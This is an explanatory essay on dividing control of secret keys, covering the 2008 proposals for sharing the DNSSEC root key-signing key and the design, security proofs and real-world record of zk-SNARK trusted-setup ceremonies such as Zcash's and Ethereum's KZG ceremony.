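The only current volunteer from China has held a recovery share since 2010. This gives China no control over the KSK, because recovery requires any five of the seven shares and ordinary signing requires none. The volunteers are private individuals who sent IANA a statement of interest, and they don't represent their countries. They also cannot have a direct affiliation with ICANN or Verisign.

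Suppose, though, that every officer obeyed the government of the country listed for them. In Culpeper, the American government could activate the KSK with the help of two other governments. In El Segundo, where no officer is American, it would need three. No coalition without the American government could succeed this way, even if it commanded every foreign officer, because the officers can't enter the safe room without IANA's staff. The American government wouldn't need a coalition if it were willing to drill open the officers' safe deposit boxes.

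### The proposals to divide control

People recognized this problem before IANA generated the first KSK. According to Syracuse University, news in 2007 of a US Department of Homeland Security report raised fears that the US government meant to control the "master keys" to the internet. The Internet Governance Project, a group of academics, responded with a plan to reduce American control without a power-sharing scheme between governments, set out in *Securing The Root* (Kuerbis and Mueller, 2007).

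The Internet Governance Project's *Securing the Root* (2007), a web version of the proposal, describes how a small number of non-governmental root key operators would each create their own KSK and ZSK. The company maintaining the root zone would combine the public keys into one set, and every operator would sign that set. Each operator would also sign a copy of the zone with its own ZSK, and the maintainer would merge the signed copies. A resolver could use any operator's KSK as its trust anchor.

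This plan divided authority among several keys without splitting any of them. Any one operator could therefore deceive a resolver that trusted it, so misuse required only one party. The Internet Governance Project recognised that a rogue operator might sign an altered zone, and suggested that the maintainer and the operators audit the files before publication. An audit would catch a false entry in the published zone, but not a forged answer that a rogue operator sent directly to a victim.

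However, the plan also let resolver operators choose how many trust anchors to use, depending on the assurance they wanted. A cautious resolver operator could have set its own threshold by requiring valid signatures from several operators, if its software supported that. A government could have required the signature of an operator it trusted in addition to two that it didn't, without persuading anyone else to adopt the same rule.

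Verisign's *Root Zone Signing Proposal* (September 2008) proposed keeping a single KSK and dividing control over it among the 12 organisations that run the root servers, which publish the root zone to the rest of the internet. Under this "M of N" method, at least M of the N organisations must agree before anyone can use the key. M would be one fewer than half of those present when the key was created, or five if all 12 attended. Once a year, the operators would meet in a secure room in Mountain View, California, to authorise the next twelve months' signatures.

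Kane (2008), writing on Verisign's behalf in *DNSSEC Root Zone Signing Proposal*, said that sharing the KSK would guard against the failure or capture of any one organisation. Verisign offered to be the custodian, which would keep the key safe but be unable to use it, though only as long as the hardware worked as described. The operators' plastic keys would contain a serial number but no part of the private key, which would be stored whole in Verisign's HSM. Verisign conceded that tamper-resistant devices are not tamper-proof and need a secure building around them, which in this plan would be Verisign's own. The plan was stronger than today's ceremonies in one respect, because each operator would choose and memorise a PIN, which could not be obtained by drilling open a lock.

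The Internet Governance Project's *VeriSign's plan to sign the root* (2008) objected to the choice of operators. Nine of the 12 organisations were American, and in a dispute between the United States and anyone else they would act as one. Signing required five operators, so the Americans could sign without any foreign participation. Blocking a signature required eight refusals, so the Americans could also do that, while the three foreign operators could neither sign nor block on their own.

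The Internet Governance Project counted the 13 root servers rather than the 12 organisations, and judged that ten were under American law and six were under substantial influence from the US government. It wanted use of the KSK to require more than six of the 13, and preferably more than ten. A threshold of 11 would have required at least one foreign operator, but any three refusals would have prevented use of the key. The Project acknowledged that a high threshold makes a key harder to use, and suggested either a more diverse set of root operators or a different group.

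### The sixth process flow

The US government then asked the public about six possible arrangements. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the Department of Commerce that authorised changes to the root zone, set them out in *Enhancing the Security and Stability of the Internet's Domain Name and Addressing* (2008). In the first three, an outside organisation would create the KSK. The fourth resembled a proposal from ICANN and placed both the KSK and the ZSK with IANA. The fifth resembled Verisign's proposal and placed both keys with Verisign.

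The sixth went further by having several root key operators generate the KSK together. Each would keep a share of the private key, and a minimum number would have to participate in every signature. The NTIA gave three of five as an example but left the actual numbers open. It applied the method only to the KSK because the maintainer would use the ZSK much more often, and every additional participant makes a key harder to manage.

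The documents were unclear about whether the share holders would have to reassemble the KSK to sign. In the main notice, they generate a signature, but in the accompanying diagram, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, they use their shares to reconstitute the key. Reconstituting it would put the complete key on some device at every signing, and whoever controlled that device could copy it. If the holders could sign without assembling the key, no single HSM would contain enough to forge a signature. Creating the key safely would also have required distributed key generation, in which no participant ever holds the whole key.

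Verisign submitted its plan before the inquiry opened, so it was not a comment on the sixth flow. NTIA's *Public Comments Regarding the Deployment of DNSSEC* (2008) lists it among the background material. In its comments to the NTIA, the Internet Governance Project (2008) treated the plan as an example of the sixth flow, whereas the NTIA had likened it to the fifth. The NTIA's reading fits the hardware better, because operators in the sixth flow would hold parts of a key, but Verisign would have given them only permission to use a key that it held.

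Several of the technical commenters worried most about delay. Hoffman and other engineers wrote in *Comments regarding the signing of the DNSSEC root* (2008) that the NTIA might spend a long time weighing the claims of would-be signers. In CircleID's *Proposal for Signing the DNSSEC Root* (2008), the same group supported giving the job to a party already trusted to put information into the root. Nominet, which runs .uk, argued in *DNSSEC* (2008) that more steps or operators would add complexity without improving oversight.

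Autonomica, a Swedish root server operator, came closest to supporting the sixth flow. Its *Response to the NTIA Notice of Inquiry* (2008) favoured a shared key because it might relieve some of the political anxiety, but put speed first. It advised starting with a simple method and making sure that the KSK could be replaced, so that a better scheme with more participants could follow. If the key couldn't be replaced, its first holder would remain in the role, since nobody could be sure that it hadn't kept a copy when it handed the key over. Autonomica also warned that whoever owned the HSM might hold the key hostage.

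The Internet Governance Project, by contrast, argued against signing the root quickly. It thought the first arrangement would probably last, because leaving the existing root would become much harder once everyone relied on a single trust anchor. It recommended a temporary list of top-level domains' keys, which would allow DNSSEC to spread while governments and engineers agreed on a better way to sign the root.

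The department chose to get the root signed quickly. NTIA later wrote that commenters had asked for a signed root as soon as practically possible, consistent with security and stability. In June 2009, NTIA's *Commerce Department to Work with ICANN and VeriSign* (2009) announced an "interim approach" that the parties would deploy by the end of the year. The same month, Heineman (2009) presented a plan in which ICANN would lead KSK management in consultation with Verisign, subject to the department's approval. The Department of Commerce's *Testing and Implementation Requirements for the Initial Deployment of DNSSEC* (2009) proposed adding signatures to the existing process with as few new steps and changes of responsibility as possible.

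A KSK shared among new operators would have failed that test, however secure it was. The department gave reasons to postpone a split key, but they don't show that one was unsafe or unworkable. The Internet Governance Project was right that the first arrangement would last. IANA has replaced the KSK twice and changed its HSM supplier, as Autonomica hoped would be possible, but the scheme with more participants never followed. At least five of the people who commented in 2008, including some engineers who had discussed sharing the KSK, joined the first group of volunteers who helped guard the unsplit key in 2010.

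Operators in China, Japan and the United States later ran an experimental root together. RFC 8483, *Yeti DNS Testbed* (2018), describes how they copied the official root zone, signed the copies with Yeti's own keys and served them to resolvers that had opted in. In one experiment, each of the three coordinating operators signed with its own ZSK under a common KSK. This was closer to Kuerbis and Mueller's plan than to the sixth process flow, because any of the three could have signed a false zone alone. A misuse count of one was acceptable on a test network where nobody had much to lose.

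## How can one honest participant protect a trusted setup?

None of the 2008 proposals produced a root key generated jointly by several operators. Cryptographers working on zero-knowledge proofs have since done something similar with a different kind of secret. In a modern trusted setup, hundreds of people who may never have met each add randomness to a trapdoor, and nobody can learn the trapdoor as long as one of them is honest.

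### What the parameters are for

*Secure Sampling of Public Parameters for Succinct Zero Knowledge Proofs* (Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a server that holds a private genetic database. A client wants the server to compute a machine-learning classifier from the data, for use in medical decisions. The client needs to know the result is correct, but the server's owner won't share the data so the client can check it. A zero-knowledge proof can convince the client that the server computed the result properly from a database its owner had committed to beforehand, while revealing nothing else about the data.

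Such a proof is most useful as a single short message that anyone can check at any time. Proofs of this type, called zk-SNARKs, usually need public parameters that provers and verifiers share. Computing the parameters requires secret random numbers, and anyone who keeps those numbers can prove false statements. The digital currency Zcash uses zk-SNARKs to keep payments private. A false proof there could create money from nothing, possibly without anyone noticing.

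### A string of powers

Most recent setups produce a powers-of-tau string, named after the Greek letter τ (tau), which stands for the trapdoor. Small numbers are enough to show how it works. Start with 2, keep multiplying by 2, and after each step keep only the remainder on division by 23:

2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12, 1

The next number is 2 again, and these 11 numbers form a group. Because the list repeats every 11 steps, only an exponent's remainder when divided by 11 matters, so 2<sup>15</sup> is the same as 2<sup>4</sup>, or 16.

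In a small example that uses arithmetic modulo 23, a powers-of-tau string lists 2 raised to the powers τ, τ², τ³ and so on. Powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat every 11 steps, so each exponent can be replaced by its remainder after division by 11. If τ is 6, the exponents 6, 36 and 216 leave remainders of 6, 3 and 7, and the string begins 18, 8, 13.

Anyone who sees the 18 can find it in sixth place on the list and conclude that τ is 6. Real setups use groups of elliptic curve points that are far too large to search. Ben-Sasson and colleagues assume groups with at least 2<sup>250</sup> elements for a security level at which the best known attack takes around 2<sup>128</sup> steps. Finding the exponent in such a group is the discrete logarithm problem, and the secrecy of τ depends on how hard that problem is.

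With the string, people can commit to a polynomial without knowing τ. To commit to x + 3, for example, the committer multiplies the first element, 18, by 2³ to get 144, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 23. Because 18 is 2<sup>τ</sup>, this 6 is 2<sup>τ+3</sup>, and its exponent is the polynomial evaluated at τ. A polynomial can have thousands of coefficients and encode a large file, but the commitment is always a single group element.

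The committer can later prove the polynomial's value at a chosen point. For example, x + 3 equals 4 at x = 1. The proof works because P(x) − y is divisible by x − z exactly when P(z) = y. Here (x + 3 − 4) ÷ (x − 1) is 1, so the committer publishes a commitment to the constant 1, which is 2<sup>1</sup> = 2. The verifier then checks, without seeing the exponents, that this quotient multiplied by τ − 1 equals τ + 3 − 4.

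Suppose the committer wants to claim that the value is 5. Dividing x − 2 by x − 1 leaves a remainder, so there is no polynomial to commit to. But someone who knows that τ is 6 can divide numbers instead of polynomials. Substituting 6 for x gives 4 ÷ 5, so they need a number that gives 4 modulo 11 when multiplied by 5. That number is 3, because 15 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 11. They publish 2³ = 8, and the false claim passes the check.

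Cryptographers could avoid the trapdoor by committing with group elements that have no known relation to one another. Vitalik Buterin (2022), a founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, explains in *How do trusted setups work?* that the verifier would then have to take every element into account, so checking a proof would take time proportional to the length of the data. In a powers-of-tau string, the same hidden factor links each element to the next, and a verifier can use that link to check a proof in constant time.

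Forgery works similarly in Groth16, a widely used zk-SNARK. According to *Snarky Ceremonies* (Kohlweiss, Maller and colleagues, 2021), its proofs were the smallest in the literature at the time. A proof consists of three group elements that must satisfy one equation. An honest prover needs the private data to compute them, but someone with the trapdoor can choose two at random and solve the equation for the third. The forged proof looks exactly like a genuine one, so nobody could detect a leaked trapdoor by inspecting proofs.

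### Adding a secret without learning the others

If one person chose τ and computed the string, everyone else would have to trust that this person had forgotten τ. With several participants, each takes a turn updating the string. The initial string consists entirely of 2s, which corresponds to a trapdoor of τ = 1. Each participant picks a fresh secret r, raises the *k*-th element of the current string to the power r<sup>*k*</sup> for every *k*, publishes the result, and deletes r.

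If the *k*-th element had the exponent τ<sup>*k*</sup> before, it has the exponent (rτ)<sup>*k*</sup> afterwards. The output is therefore another powers-of-tau string, and its trapdoor is the old one multiplied by r. The participant can do all this without knowing the old trapdoor. With three parties whose secrets are 3, 5 and 7, the string develops as follows:

| Turn | Secret | First element | Second element | Third element | Combined trapdoor |
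|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Party A | 3 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Party B | 5 | 16 | 9 | 6 | 15, which leaves 4 |
| Party C | 7 | 18 | 8 | 13 | 105, which leaves 6 |

The final string is the same 18, 8, 13 as before, but this time nobody chose the 6.

Suppose A and C collude. Their secrets multiply to 21, which leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 11, but they don't know that B's secret is 5. Each of the ten possible values for B's secret would give a different combined trapdoor, so A and C can learn nothing about the trapdoor from their own secrets. The XOR exercise with three strings worked the same way.

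However, A and C also saw B turn an 8 into a 16. In this tiny group, they can try the powers of 8 one after another, and the fifth gives 16. In a real group, B's secret is protected only because no known method would find it in any reasonable time. XOR hides a string even from a conspirator with unlimited computing power, whereas a powers-of-tau string contains all the information needed to calculate τ. Vitalik Buterin mentions that quantum computers might make elliptic curves unusable. An attacker with such a computer could calculate τ from a published string even if every participant had been honest, which would matter for any system still using those parameters.

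### Catching a bad contribution

A dishonest participant can do worse than remember a secret. C could discard B's string and publish a new one, 13, 9, 4, made from the 7 alone. This is a valid powers-of-tau string, but C knows its trapdoor.

To catch such tricks, setups use two elliptic-curve groups and a function called a pairing. If G and H are the starting elements of the two groups, as 2 is in the small example, the pairing e satisfies

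e(G<sup>a</sup>, H<sup>b</sup>) = e(G, H)<sup>ab</sup>

With it, anyone can check that one hidden exponent is the product of two others without learning any of them. Each contributor publishes H<sup>r</sup> along with the new string. If P is the first element before the update and P′ the first element after it, everyone can check that

e(P′, H) = e(P, H<sup>r</sup>)

This holds only if the new trapdoor is the old one multiplied by r. For the replacement string to pass, C would have to publish H^(7/t), where t is the combined trapdoor of A and B, but C doesn't know t.

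Contributors must also prove that they know r. In the version Kohlweiss and colleagues analyse, a hash function turns the contributor's published values into an unpredictable group element R. The contributor publishes R<sup>r</sup>, and everyone checks that e(R<sup>r</sup>, H) = e(R, H<sup>r</sup>). Because nobody knows how R relates to the other elements, the only known way to compute R<sup>r</sup> is to know r. A contributor therefore can't assemble an update from values other people have published.

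The rest of the string must also be correct, which means its exponents must be successive powers of τ, each τ times the one before. In the example, the exponents are 6, 3 and 7, and multiplying by 6 leads from 6 to 3 and from 3 to 7 once the remainders are taken. Anyone can confirm each step with a pairing, using the published element H<sup>τ</sup>. This is slow for a string with thousands of elements, so Vitalik Buterin describes a shortcut. The verifier gives each element a random weight, combines all the elements, then combines them again after moving every weight along by one place. A single pairing check shows whether the second combination is τ times the first. A string with a wrong element still passes with probability one in 11 in the small group, but less than one in 2<sup>250</sup> in a real one.

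Finally, a contributor could choose r = 0. Every element would become 1 and the trapdoor would be 0, erasing all earlier contributions. Verifiers therefore reject any string whose first element is 1.

None of these checks can show that r was random or that the contributor deleted it. A contributor who uses their birthday as r and leaves it where others can read it will still pass them all. The setup therefore relies on the honest participant to choose r at random and delete it, which nobody else can verify.

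### How the security proofs developed

Ben-Sasson and colleagues designed an earlier protocol in which all the participants first commit to their secrets and then take turns using them. They proved that it remains secure even if *n* − 1 of the *n* participants are malicious. Anyone can run a program on the published messages to confirm that the participants followed the procedure. For the parameters of Zerocash, the design on which Zcash is based, the protocol took 3*n* + 3 rounds and nearly four hours of computation per participant.

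All the parties had to be chosen in advance, and they had to guard their secrets until the end. Misuse would have required all *n* parties, but any one of them could stop the protocol from finishing by leaving, as with a signing key that needs every holder. The others would know who was responsible. According to the Electric Coin Company's *Improved zk-SNARK Multi-party Computation Protocol*, the version that Zcash's developers used could not scale beyond a handful of participants.

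Bowe, Gabizon and Miers (2017) removed the initial commitments in *Scalable Multi-party Computation for zk-SNARK Parameters in the Random Beacon Model*. A participant can now join, contribute and delete their secret immediately, and if someone doesn't appear, the next person takes their place. This avoids the trade-off in shared signing keys, where the number of participants needed to misuse the key and the number needed to block its use add up to *n* + 1. Forging a proof takes the secrets of everyone who contributed. No participant can stop the setup by refusing to take part, though each refusal reduces the number of people who would have to collude.

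The protocol Pruden and Matlala (2021) describe has two phases. The first produces a general powers-of-tau string that can serve any computation up to a certain size, and the second adapts it to one particular computation. Several projects can therefore share a first phase, but each needs its own second phase.

The commitments had guarded against the last participant, who can see the string so far and try one secret after another until the result has some feature they like. Getting a first bit of 0, for example, takes two attempts on average. Bowe and colleagues dealt with this by ending each phase with a random beacon, a public value that nobody could have predicted in time to exploit it. The beacon adds no secrecy, because everyone knows its value, but it stops the last participant from choosing the result. Bowe and colleagues also showed that the setup stays secure if an attacker has limited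 influence over the beacon. This matters because practical setups, as Kohlweiss and colleagues note, took the beacon from a hash of a recent blockchain block, which block producers can bias.

In 2018, Groth, Kohlweiss, Maller and two co-authors constructed a proof system whose parameters anyone can update at any time. Its proofs are sound if at least one of the updaters was honest. A newcomer who distrusts everyone so far can therefore add a secret and rely on the updated parameters, although the update doesn't protect people who accepted false proofs earlier. Groth16 doesn't allow this, because the second phase of its setup builds on the finished first phase, so reopening the first would mean discarding the second. Later updatable systems improved on the 2018 design, but Kohlweiss and colleagues still considered them less efficient than Groth16.

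In 2021, Kohlweiss and colleagues proved that a slightly simplified version of the 2017 protocol is secure without a beacon. Where earlier work had tried to ensure that the parameters were perfectly random, they proved only that the last participant's influence does not help anyone forge a proof. Their result also covers setups that used a poor beacon, because a beacon can do no more harm than one additional dishonest participant.

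An attacker who doesn't know private data that makes a statement true has only a negligible chance of getting an honest verifier to accept a proof of it, even if the attacker took part in the setup. This guarantee holds if the parameters pass the public checks and each phase includes at least one honest update.

The argument shows that a forger could be used to solve the discrete logarithm problem. Kohlweiss and colleagues hide an unsolved instance of the problem in the honest participant's update, so that participant's secret is the unknown answer. The attacker's proof then yields an equation containing this unknown. If the equation holds for every value of the unknown, the private data can be extracted from the attacker's calculations, so the statement was true. Otherwise, solving the equation reveals the answer to the discrete logarithm instance, which is assumed to be too hard to solve.

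This relies on the idealised assumptions that the attacker can make new group elements only by combining ones already seen, and that the hash function behaves like a source of random values. Kohlweiss and colleagues argue that nobody has proved Groth16 secure in a weaker idealised model, so the setup requires no stronger assumptions than Groth16's users have already accepted.

They also found that the 2017 paper had not proved enough about the contributors' proofs of knowledge to support their own argument. Its analysis did not cover an attacker who studies other participants' contributions and tries to exploit them, which anyone can do in a public ceremony. They proved the stronger property for a slightly modified version. By then, at least eight projects had used the protocol, and it had been in use for several years without such a proof.

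Each phase needs at least one honest participant. If everyone in the second phase colludes, they can forge proofs, even if a thousand honest people took part in the first. The misuse count, or the number of people who must collude to forge proofs, is therefore the number of participants in the smaller phase. A project that reuses a well-known first phase still has to find trustworthy people for its own second phase.

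Someone who contributed to both phases knows that they were honest, so they only need to verify the chain of updates from their own contribution onwards. A government that took part could do the same, without having to judge whether any other participant was honest.

Proofs reveal nothing about the private data, even if every participant was dishonest, as long as the parameters pass the public checks. Colluding participants could use the trapdoor to create false proofs, but not to read the private data behind other people's proofs.

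### When the guarantee holds

The guarantee rests on four conditions:

- Nobody needs the secret again.
- Each contributor chooses their own machine and code.
- Anyone can check every contribution by mathematics alone.
- Anyone left out can see that their contribution is missing.

Nobody needs the secret again, so a contributor has to protect it for only a few minutes and can then destroy the only copy. This leaves no backup to steal and no device to keep in service. Keys that must keep signing don't have this advantage.

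Users who need new parameters have to hold another setup. *Layer 2 Coordinated Trusted Setup for Continuous CRS Generation* (Hassan and Rouhani, 2026) proposes doing this at regular intervals. In its design, the computers that order a blockchain's transactions also run the setups. A random subset makes the parameters for each period, and the old parameters remain available until the network has processed all outstanding proofs. Participants commit to their secrets first so that nobody can choose a secret in response to the others. Based on the analysis by Kohlweiss and colleagues, this precaution is probably unnecessary for Groth16.

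Replacing the secret regularly limits the damage from any one leak, but every round needs its own honest participant, so a daily setup needs far more participants per round than a one-time setup. Suppose a third of a large pool of computers is dishonest and each round draws five at random. All five will be dishonest in about one round in 243. With a new round every day, the chance of this happening at least once in a year is 78%. Drawing 20 computers each time reduces that yearly chance to about one in ten million.

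The contributors' freedom to choose their own equipment matters because an honest person's computer can still leak the secret. If a thousand honest people run the same program and its random number generator is rigged, the program's author can calculate every secret, so one dishonest person is enough to break the setup. The Ethereum Foundation's *Announcing the KZG Ceremony* (2023) states that breaking its setup would take either collusion by every participant or a bug in every implementation. The setup would also fail if some participants colluded and the rest used faulty software.

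The foundation offered a browser page where contributing took less than a minute, but it also encouraged people to write their own software. These programs needed only to do multiplication in the two groups, and some people finished writing theirs in an afternoon. The foundation could let strangers do this because the server would reject an incorrect contribution. Vitalik Buterin also recommends using several independently written programs and different operating systems.

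The third condition makes this freedom possible. Witnesses at a DNSSEC ceremony have to watch people and seals because they can't check what happens inside the HSM. In a powers-of-tau setup, a sceptic can run the checks years later on their own computer, without knowing what equipment the contributors used. But the checks protect only against departures from the published formula. If the formula is wrong, honest participants can't help. Kohlweiss and colleagues mention a typo in the paper behind Zcash's original proofs that would have allowed unlimited counterfeiting. Participants also have to accept the elliptic curves, although these usually have no trapdoor of their own.

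The mathematical checks also can't show whether a hundred contributions came from a hundred people or from one person using a hundred names. A coordinator who admitted only friends, or only themselves under different names, would produce a transcript that passed every check, so exclusion has to be visible. Contributors can look for their own update in the final transcript and protest if it is missing, though outsiders may not know whether the coordinator refused it or the contributor never sent it.

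*Powers-of-Tau to the People* (Nikolaenko, Ragsdale and colleagues, 2022) replaced the coordinator with a program on the Ethereum blockchain. The program checks each contribution and publicly stores the latest valid string, and no individual operator can turn people away. However, *Lite-PoT* (Ng, Moreno-Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) cites a cost of $315 for a single contribution to a string of about a thousand elements, which would discourage the wide participation the method is meant to attract.

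*Lite-PoT* makes longer strings affordable by checking less in advance. The program on the blockchain verifies that the contributor knows the new secret but doesn't check that the string is well formed. Anyone who later finds an error can submit a short proof of it, and the program goes back to the last valid string. This allows strings of about 32,000 elements, roughly 16 times as long as before. An operator can also bundle many contributions into one update, and since anyone may act as an operator, people whom one operator ignores can use another or submit their own. The detection count is one, but only if at least one honest person examines each string and reports any bad one.

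Two governments could detect an exclusion without this machinery, because each would know its own contribution and could check for itself whether the other had left it out.

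## How have trusted-setup ceremonies held up in practice?

No publicly known forgery has come from participants in a trusted setup pooling their secrets. The known failures had other causes. In one case, honest participants followed a formula that contained an error, and in two others the developers never ran the second phase. The record appears good, but a competent forger with the trapdoor would leave little evidence.

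### Six participants and a journalist's phone

Six participants in six places generated Zcash's first parameters over a weekend in October 2016. Electric Coin Company's *The Design of the Ceremony*, written by Zooko Wilcox, a participant and the company's chief executive at the time, describes the precautions. Each participant bought a new computer, removed its radios before switching it on and never connected it to a network. Each used a second computer to communicate with the other participants and carried messages between the two machines on write-once DVDs. If somebody later discovered a flaw in a DVD drive, investigators could check the discs for messages that had exploited it.

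Wilcox picked people he trusted and hid three of them behind pseudonyms. One worked for NCC Group, a security firm the company had secretly hired, which also tried to break into a spare machine. Another was Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer and outspoken critic of Zcash. He did his part while driving across Canada with his laptop in a foil-lined cardboard box, then burned the laptop with a propane torch. *SoK* (Wang, Cohney and Bonneau, 2025), a survey of more than 40 setups, also lists the whistleblower Edward Snowden among the participants.

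IEEE Spectrum's *The Crazy Security Behind the Birth of Zcash, the Inside Story* is a journalist's account of watching Wilcox's station in a Colorado hotel room. She reports that her phone suddenly began playing the participants' video call, which she had never joined. An initial examination of the phone found no explanation. Eran Tromer, a computer scientist who worked with Zcash, had shown that a microphone can pick up a secret key from the sounds a laptop makes while using the key. He thought it extremely unlikely that anyone had done this with her phone, partly because the attacker would have needed to study the software beforehand. Even a successful attack would have exposed only one of the six secrets.

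The company had kept that software secret until the ceremony was over, which made such attacks harder but prevented outsiders from reviewing it. Bryan Ford, a computer scientist in Lausanne, told the journalist that only the participants' secrets should have needed hiding.

Todd was more worried about the software than about eavesdroppers. All six participants ran the same program, and he knew of no independent audit of the process that turned its source code into the discs they used. He wrote that the ceremony meant nothing until someone did that audit. He later withdrew his account of the event pending answers about the discs, and said the setup should not be called a multi-party computation.

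In CoinDesk's *Zcash and the Art of Security Theater*, Todd put the chance that he had finished without being compromised at between 50% and 90%, even though he had torched his laptop. The setup would fail only if all six participants were compromised. If their risks were independent, that would happen once in 64 ceremonies with a 50% chance of compromise for each, and once in a million with a 10% chance. But if there is also a 1% chance that somebody sabotaged the program they all ran, the overall risk is at least 1%, and adding participants who run the same program does not reduce it.

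### From six contributors to 141,416

For its next parameters, Zcash switched to the protocol in which people contribute one after another and can leave as soon as they finish. Wang and colleagues count 87 contributions to the first phase, called Powers of Tau, and 91 to the second, which produced the parameters for the 2018 Sapling upgrade. Each first-phase contribution took about two and a half hours.

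Some contributors took unusual steps to obtain randomness. CoinDesk's *Latest Zcash Ceremony Used Chernobyl Waste* (2018) describes a contribution that used radioactive graphite from the core of the Chernobyl reactor. A Geiger tube detected the radiation, and a circuit turned the pulses into digits. This protects against a computer with a poor random number generator, but the contributor still has to trust the computer to use the digits and then erase them.

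Ethereum's KZG ceremony, named after a type of polynomial commitment, was far larger. It produced parameters for an upgrade that made it cheaper for other networks to post data to Ethereum. According to the Ethereum Foundation, the ceremony received 141,416 contributions between 13 January and 8 August 2023, an average of about one every two minutes.

The small size of the KZG ceremony's parameters made wide participation possible. Wang and colleagues estimate that each contributor had to process about 7 megabytes of data, which took three minutes. By contrast, the trading platform DeGate asked its contributors to process 370 gigabytes over 14 hours, and only five people took part.

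A central server put the KZG contributors in a queue and checked their work. To keep out spam, it required them to sign in with a GitHub account or an Ethereum address, and about 93% chose Ethereum. At first, an address qualified if it had sent three transactions before the ceremony began. In April the organisers raised the minimum to 128, then lowered it in steps to eight. New addresses therefore didn't qualify, but anyone who already had several active ones could contribute several times.

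Signing in to the KZG ceremony did not ensure that each contributor was "a unique human", as the Ethereum Foundation's *KZG Ceremony Content*, the text for the website, had said it would. The Foundation later found that many contributions came from linked addresses controlled by a single person or group. It advised against using the contributor list to decide who should receive free tokens. Some people may have contributed repeatedly because they hoped for such a giveaway.

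The server also blocked accounts that contacted it too often, including those of honest contributors, and the organisers had to clear the blocklist four times. These mistakes did not affect the security of a setup with so many participants, but they would matter in one with only two or three governments.

### How many contributors were independent?

The Foundation correctly argues that repeated contributions did no harm, because each one still added randomness. But they added less protection than the same number of contributions from different people would have. Someone who contributes a thousand times under different names and keeps every secret holds a thousand of the secrets needed for forgery.

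A setup needs few independent contributors to be secure. If each has a 90% chance of leaking their secret, a hundred contributors would all leak in only about three of every 100,000 ceremonies, and with a thousand the chance is negligible. The other 140,000 contributions add almost no security by this calculation, but they make it more likely that a sceptical outsider knows and trusts somebody who took part.

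A fault that many contributors share is a more realistic danger. Most people probably used the browser page, which combined a phrase they typed, their mouse movements and random numbers from the browser. Someone who tampered with the page could have made it ignore all three.

People who wrote their own software reduced this risk, and Wang and colleagues count ten implementations. But four of the seven command-line programs the Foundation lists used the same library, blst, for their elliptic-curve arithmetic.

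For two weeks in April 2023, the organisers closed the queue to the public and gave 14 contributors more time. The Ethereum Foundation hoped these special contributions would be harder to fake and less likely to fail together. One team computed its contribution aboard a satellite. Another set off four pounds of explosive, used a seismograph to turn the vibrations into random numbers, and then destroyed the storage media with a rifle. Several contributors worked on offline computers.

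Twelve of the 14 nevertheless used the same program, written in Go, with the same cryptographic library. Isolating or destroying the computer would have prevented many leaks, but it couldn't have made up for a rigged program. One of the other two came from a team that wrote its program in JavaScript, and the other from a developer who wrote both an iPhone app and the library it used. These two probably did more to protect against faulty software than the satellite did.

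Setups can also share contributors. *Perpetual Powers of Tau* is a first phase that has been open since 2019. At least 15 of the setups that Wang and colleagues list start from its 54th contribution, so collusion among everyone who had contributed by then would expose them all. But the second phase is often weaker. A version of the payment service ZKP2P had only eight second-phase contributors.

### The flaw that honesty could not fix

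On 1 March 2018, Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind Zcash, found a small mathematical mistake in the 2014 paper that described Zcash's original proof system (Hackett, *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed ‘Infinite Counterfeit’ Cryptocurrency*, 2019). The paper's instructions for generating parameters produced extra values that provers never needed. Anyone with those values could turn a proof of one statement into a valid-looking proof of another, and so create counterfeit Zcash.

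The six participants in 2016 would have produced these values even if all of them were honest, because their software followed the paper. The standard Zcash software left the values out of the parameters that users downloaded, but the values remained in the ceremony's transcript, which the company had published so that anyone could check the work.

Electric Coin Company (2019) acknowledged that the 2014 scheme had never had a dedicated security proof. The 2014 paper relied instead on the scheme's similarity to an earlier one with a proof. An outside researcher who examined the paper in 2015 found a different mistake but missed this one. Zcash's cryptographers also missed it, even when they tried to write a proof for the paper Gabizon was about to present.

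Only four people at the company knew about the flaw until the repair was in place. They removed the transcript from the internet and told anyone who asked that it had been deleted by accident. They then hid the repair in the Sapling upgrade, which moved Zcash to a different proof system on 28 October 2018. Three weeks later, one of them rebuilt the transcript from the participants' DVDs and republished it. The company disclosed the flaw in February 2019.

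The deception was probably justified, since counterfeiters could now use the transcript and the company couldn't recall copies people had already downloaded. But for more than eight months, the company withheld the transcript from members of the public who wanted to check the ceremony and left them with a false explanation for its absence. Andrew Miller, one of the six participants, said Zcash had been lucky. According to Sophos' *Zcash fixed a flaw that permitted unlimited counterfeiting* (2019), he thought the risk would have been much higher if the company had circulated the transcript more effectively.

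The company believes that nobody exploited the flaw, because finding it took rare expertise and an analysis of the blockchain did not turn up the traces that one kind of attack might have left. The company also monitored the total value held in the affected private addresses, which would fall below zero if withdrawals exceeded deposits. This test can miss a lot of counterfeiting. If users deposit 100 coins and a forger withdraws 30 counterfeit ones, the total is still 70, and nothing looks wrong until the honest users try to withdraw all their money. The test does limit how much a forger could have taken out. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* is more cautious, saying that nobody knows whether anyone used the flaw.

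### Setups that nobody finished

The security firm zkSecurity describes two exploits in early 2026 as the first two known attacks on zero-knowledge applications in use. Both applications relied on Groth16, whose setup needs a second phase for each computation. The software starts that phase with public placeholder values, which the first contributor is supposed to randomise. The developers prepared the phase but never contributed to it, and they deployed their applications with the placeholders still in place.

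Veil, a private payment service, had no contributors to the second phase of its setup, so an attacker could forge a proof without colluding with anyone or stealing a secret. An attacker drained its entire balance, 2.9 ether worth about $5,000. Within days, security researchers found the same omission in Foom, a lottery that ran on two networks.

Accounts of what happened to Foom differ. Rekt's *Default Settings* (2026) reported that it had lost $2.26 million. zkSecurity, one of whose staff took part, says that two groups of well-meaning hackers emptied the lottery of about $1.4 million to protect the money from thieves. Rekt's *The Unfinished Proof* also attributes the withdrawals to rescuers. Veil is therefore the clear case of theft, but Foom shows how much money the same omission could put at risk.

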